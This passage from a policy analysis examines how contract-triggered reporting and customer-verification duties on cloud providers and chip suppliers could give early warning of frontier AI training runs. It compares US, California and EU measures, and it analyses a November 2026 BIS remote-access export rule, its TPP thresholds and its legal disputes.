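But the developer might order the cluster without saying what it is for. Even if the order is large, it is then unclear whether the provider is aware of a high probability of training, since the developer may want the chips to serve users. A cautious provider would report every large foreign order, and the government would receive many reports about clusters that never train a frontier model. Less cautious providers would wait until they learned more, perhaps from telemetry after the run had started, which is too late for the contract to serve as an early warning.

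BSA, a trade group for software companies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, both objected to the proposal. A provider has to find out which customers are foreign before it can verify them, so it would have to question nearly everyone, including people who rent a single small machine. In the invented example of a provider with 10,000 customers, only 100 rented enough computing power for a frontier-scale run. Checking thousands of customers to find those 100 would be wasteful, but the identity checks were mainly meant to catch hackers, who need very little computing power.

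The knowledge standard also affects privacy, because a provider that could be penalized for what it should have known has a reason to watch its customers' work more closely. Many customers choose a provider because it promises not to watch their work. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies. A regulation can't override a statute, so a routine reporting duty might need clearer support from Congress than an executive order provides.

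Commerce first asked for comments on the identity checks in September 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. US providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers as of spring 2026, according to the letter in Issues in Science and Technology.

The proposal would have missed American developers in any case, because it concerned foreign customers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed another rule, also to implement the 2023 order, that would have required US companies to report every quarter on any frontier training they planned for the next six months. Companies would often have had to report before signing a contract, and the rule would also have covered those that own their chips, but the government would have had to rely on developers'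 own accounts of their plans.

### Asking about intent in California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have needed procedures to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the "prospective customer" intended to train such a model. Initially, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

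The word "prospective" implies that the operator would ask before providing the machines, although the duty depended on use. An operator could tell from the order whether the customer would have enough computing power, but would mostly have to rely on what the customer said about its intent.

The bill would also have required an operator to recheck a repeat customer's information and make a new assessment before each use large enough to train a covered model. This would have covered later runs under a long contract, but the operator would have needed telemetry or a contract term requiring notice to learn of them.

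The bill used the same minimum cluster speed as the 2023 executive order, so it also would not have covered some clusters large enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which places duties on frontier developers but not on the companies that rent them computing power. It applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that total.

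### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

Recital 112, part of the explanatory text before the Act's binding articles, gives the reason for the second of these dates. Training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so developers can know before training is complete that they will cross the threshold. Egan and Heim make a similar argument about early orders, but here the resulting duty falls on the developer and not on the company renting out the chips. The recital's wording also guarantees less advance notice than a duty triggered by a contract would, because "before training is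 complete" could be as late as the day before training ends.

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 17,000 B200s passes 10^25 FLOP on its ninth day. A developer that hadn't foreseen this would have to notify the Commission by day 23. If it chose the size of the run when it signed for the cluster, the notice would be due about 86 days before training began. The Commission may find it hard to prove when a developer knew it would pass 10^25 FLOP, but the contract would help, because a company that rented 17,000 B200s for a single project could hardly claim it didn't expect to.

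The European duty also covers developers that never sign a cloud contract. Google has to notify the Commission about a model it trains on its own TPUs if it offers that model in the EU. Training on another continent doesn't remove the duty, but a developer that keeps a model out of the European market may not have to notify the Commission.

### The rule of November 2026

Only one of these measures, an export control, requires companies to look into their compute customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, published it on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to keep certain foreign companies from using rented US chips to train advanced AI models,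 after Chinese companies turned to data centres in Southeast Asia.

Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the roughly two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

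The words "will provide" extend the licence requirement to capacity that has been contracted but not yet provided. If a data centre has signed a contract with a Chinese developer but has no machines yet, the supplier needs a licence before shipping them. If the chips are already in place, the operator needs a licence before it starts serving the new customer. Either way, the duty arises before training can begin on the new capacity.

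The rule's narrow scope limits its use as a warning of frontier training. It doesn't apply to Anthropic renting chips for its own models, however large the cluster. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, because they haven't been exported. A Chinese company renting chips in a Virginia data centre would therefore fall outside the rule, although the 2024 proposal would have covered it.

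### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can calculate, adjusted for the precision of the numbers. One multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers,

TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are just over the limit of 12,000,000.

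For chips whose TPP comes from their 16-bit speed, dividing the threshold by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s. Over 90 days at 34% utilisation, that comes to

7.5×10^17 × 0.34 × 7.8×10^6 seconds ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP.

A customer at the limit would therefore need over twelve years to complete 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that would catch a 90-day run of that size would be about 600 million TPP, fifty times the limit.

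| Capacity | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AWS block of 512 H100s | 8.1 million | 0.7 | 1.3×10^24 |
| 758 H100s | 12.0 million | 1.0 | 2.0×10^24 |
| One AWS block of 512 B200s | 18.4 million | 1.5 | 3.0×10^24 |
| 2,048 H800s, as used for DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4 million | 2.7 | 5.4×10^24 |
| 17,000 B200s | 612 million | 51 | 1.0×10^26 |

The low limit makes more sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from training any useful models. Even so, a company renting 757 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about five months. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

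TPP is an imperfect guide to training speed. National Law Review lists the B300 at 54,000 and the B200 at 36,000, so it takes 223 B300s or 334 B200s to exceed the limit. But the B300's higher rating comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, and the two chips are about equally fast in the 16-bit format common in training. At the limit, a customer with B300s could do only about 1.3×10^24 FLOP of 16-bit training in 90 days.

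Because TPP is a rate, the provider can apply the threshold using only the contract, by multiplying the number of chips by their rating. It doesn't need telemetry, since how the chips are used doesn't affect the total. The definition has no minimum period, so on its wording a customer that rents 758 H100s for a week counts the same as one that rents them for four years. The contract is insufficient only when it doesn't specify hardware, as with the bulk credits in CoreWeave's agreement with Meta, and the provider would then have to check which machines the customer was using.

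A single self-service AWS block of B200s exceeds the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule has no exception for data centres that American companies operate abroad. If AWS rented out such a block there, it would have to check the customer's ownership before confirming an online booking.

It is less clear whose capacity counts towards the total. WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding all their capacity together. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends tracking the total for each group of related customers. Ten unrelated Chinese companies each renting 80 H100s from the same data centre would together exceed the limit, though none of them could train a large model quickly.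 If BIS combines their capacity, a licence application will be weaker evidence of any one customer's plans.

### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's machines among its sites, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that digital links count, and suggests operators consider keeping restricted customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

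A developer could instead rent 757 H100s from each of many unrelated companies. It would need 51 such companies to finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and would have to coordinate the work over the internet. A training run that used all the sites at once might make them linked data centres under the definition, but each operator would know only about its own machines and might have no reason to suspect that other sites were involved.

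### What the chip supplier has to find out

Suppose a European data centre orders 17,000 B200s. Before shipping them, the supplier should obtain enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show that the supplier doesn't know of a restricted use. The supplier must be able to give that information to BIS. The checks have to establish whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The aim is to stop a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by restructuring or creating a spin-off.

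The data centre may refuse, perhaps because its contracts are confidential. Under the rule, a refusal or an inability to provide enough information is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before proceeding, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes this as a presumption that a licence is necessary when a supplier can't confirm that the use is acceptable. Banks face a similar choice when a customer won't disclose its owners, but the supplier has to question another company's customers, often in another country.

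If the supplier finds no problem and ships without a licence, it must still send the data centre a written notice. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the notice must explain that the data centre would have to obtain a licence before providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies, and that BIS's guidance on checking customers applies. The supplier must keep a record of the notice, so a data centre that later signs a contract with a Chinese developer can't easily claim it didn't know the rule. The duty also applies when the chips pass to later owners or are built into foreign-made servers.

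These duties leave much of the information with private companies. The supplier knows who the data centre's customers are, but BIS may learn their names only if it asks or someone applies for a licence. BIS can also tell particular companies in writing that they need a licence, which would be useful if it heard about a suspicious contract from another source.

In some cases a provider also has to know what its customers are doing. The rule covers a customer outside the restricted countries if that customer trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or supplies models to one. A provider could therefore need to look into a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners because of its clients, which the start-up's order for chips wouldn't show.

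The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or content for users. The exemption excludes systems that generate new text, images or software, or that incorporate a model that does. To use it, a supplier must tell BIS the restricted company's name, the capacity and what checks were made. ByteDance has an obvious use for such an exemption, since it runs TikTok. Its provider could not confirm from the contract that the capacity was for a recommender system. A classifier that only separates training from inference could not confirm this either, because companies train recommender systems too.

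Providers may respond by adding terms to their contracts. Katten recommends that they obtain statements about how customers will use the computing, including for training, and forbid restricted use and resale. It also recommends rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Under such terms, unlike those OpenAI agreed with CoreWeave, a customer that made a false statement about training could lose its cluster. The contract would then be better evidence of what the computing is for than it is now, at least for customers of foreign data centres.

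### Contracts that already exist

A data centre that was already providing this much computing to restricted companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". A Chinese developer that already had the equivalent of 17,000 B200s could have started a training run of 10^26 FLOP on the day the rule appeared and finished it by the deadline.

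BIS also says that some of these arrangements were already illegal. A 2023 export control covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, which BIS now interprets as including a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user is a Chinese company. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the computing. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company would therefore violate the older control, even though the rented chips total less than 12,000,000 TPP. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rented 5,000 to a Chinese company, it would stay under the 50% threshold, but the rented chips would total more than six times the new limit.

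BIS encourages companies that broke the older control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing. A company that hears conflicting views on whether its old contracts were legal may well not report them, and BIS would then lack the best available record of who has been renting what.

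### The dispute over legal authority

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. For example, a customer in Shanghai using a computer in Malaysia receives only the results.

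The new rule mostly works around this by regulating the chips. BIS can attach conditions to exporting an H100 and can reasonably ask who will use it. For chips already abroad, the rule treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which also needs a licence. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

The argument is strongest for a shipment that hasn't left. It is weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips legally two years ago and now signs a Chinese customer, because the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Calling the new contract a transfer comes close to regulating the service itself. WilmerHale question whether BIS has the statutory authority for every part of the rule, and add that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

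BIS's own past behaviour gives critics some support. It had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips through cloud services. A court could take that request as a sign that BIS did not already have this power, though an agency might also reasonably want Congress to settle a doubtful point. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when the rule came out.

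The rule also has an unusual origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

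### Earlier notice and its costs

The main benefit of a duty triggered by a contract is time, about three months in the worked example. The burden depends heavily on how many customers the duty covers.

A customer at the 12 million TPP limit pays about $35 million a year at AWS's list prices. Few ordinary businesses spend that much on accelerators, so a duty to check only customers above the limit would exempt nearly all customers. But the ownership checks in the 2026 rule cover "any data center customers", and a provider that adds all its restricted customers together has to identify the small ones too. A rule aimed at frontier-scale runs could be much less burdensome. With a limit of 600 million TPP, a provider could ignore every customer that rents fewer than about 16,600 B200s, although the rule would miss a developer that rents fewer and is willing to train for longer than 90 days.

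Customers' privacy depends partly on who receives the information. Under the 2024 proposal, a US provider would have sent details about its customers to the US government. Under the 2026 rule, a foreign data centre has to show its customer checks to a chip supplier, a private company that may also sell to those customers' competitors. The existence of a large contract can be a trade secret, as it was in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI. The supplier could limit the harm by asking only for proof of ownership checks and the total capacity going to restricted companies, if BIS accepted this as enough.

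The 2024 proposal had a serious weakness. It applied to US providers and their resellers, so a foreign developer could have avoided it by renting from an independent company in Europe or Asia. American providers would then have lost business, and the government would have learned less. The 2026 rule is harder to avoid this way because it applies wherever the chips are. A developer would need to find a data centre with enough advanced chips that US export law doesn't cover, or an operator willing to break the rule.

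BIS has added further controls for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips. Chip exports to these countries now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For these recipients, the exporter must file a monthly report that includes the parties, their parents, any additional end users, and the number and TPP of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports give BIS a monthly count of the chips arriving at American companies' data centres in these countries, but do not show what each company rents to whom.

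Strict rules can also reduce the information a government receives, because companies may abandon deals, as Moonshot and some chip sellers did after the November rule. Abandoned deals serve the purpose of an export control, but a government that wants to know who is preparing a large training run learns most when developers sign contracts openly and providers report them. A developer that expects a refusal has a strong reason to hide its plans.

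BIS is taking comments on the rule until mid-January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how capacity is added up as key issues for the industry to raise. Host countries may start collecting their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would show how much capacity a data centre has, but the Malaysian government would still need the rental contracts to find out who was using it.
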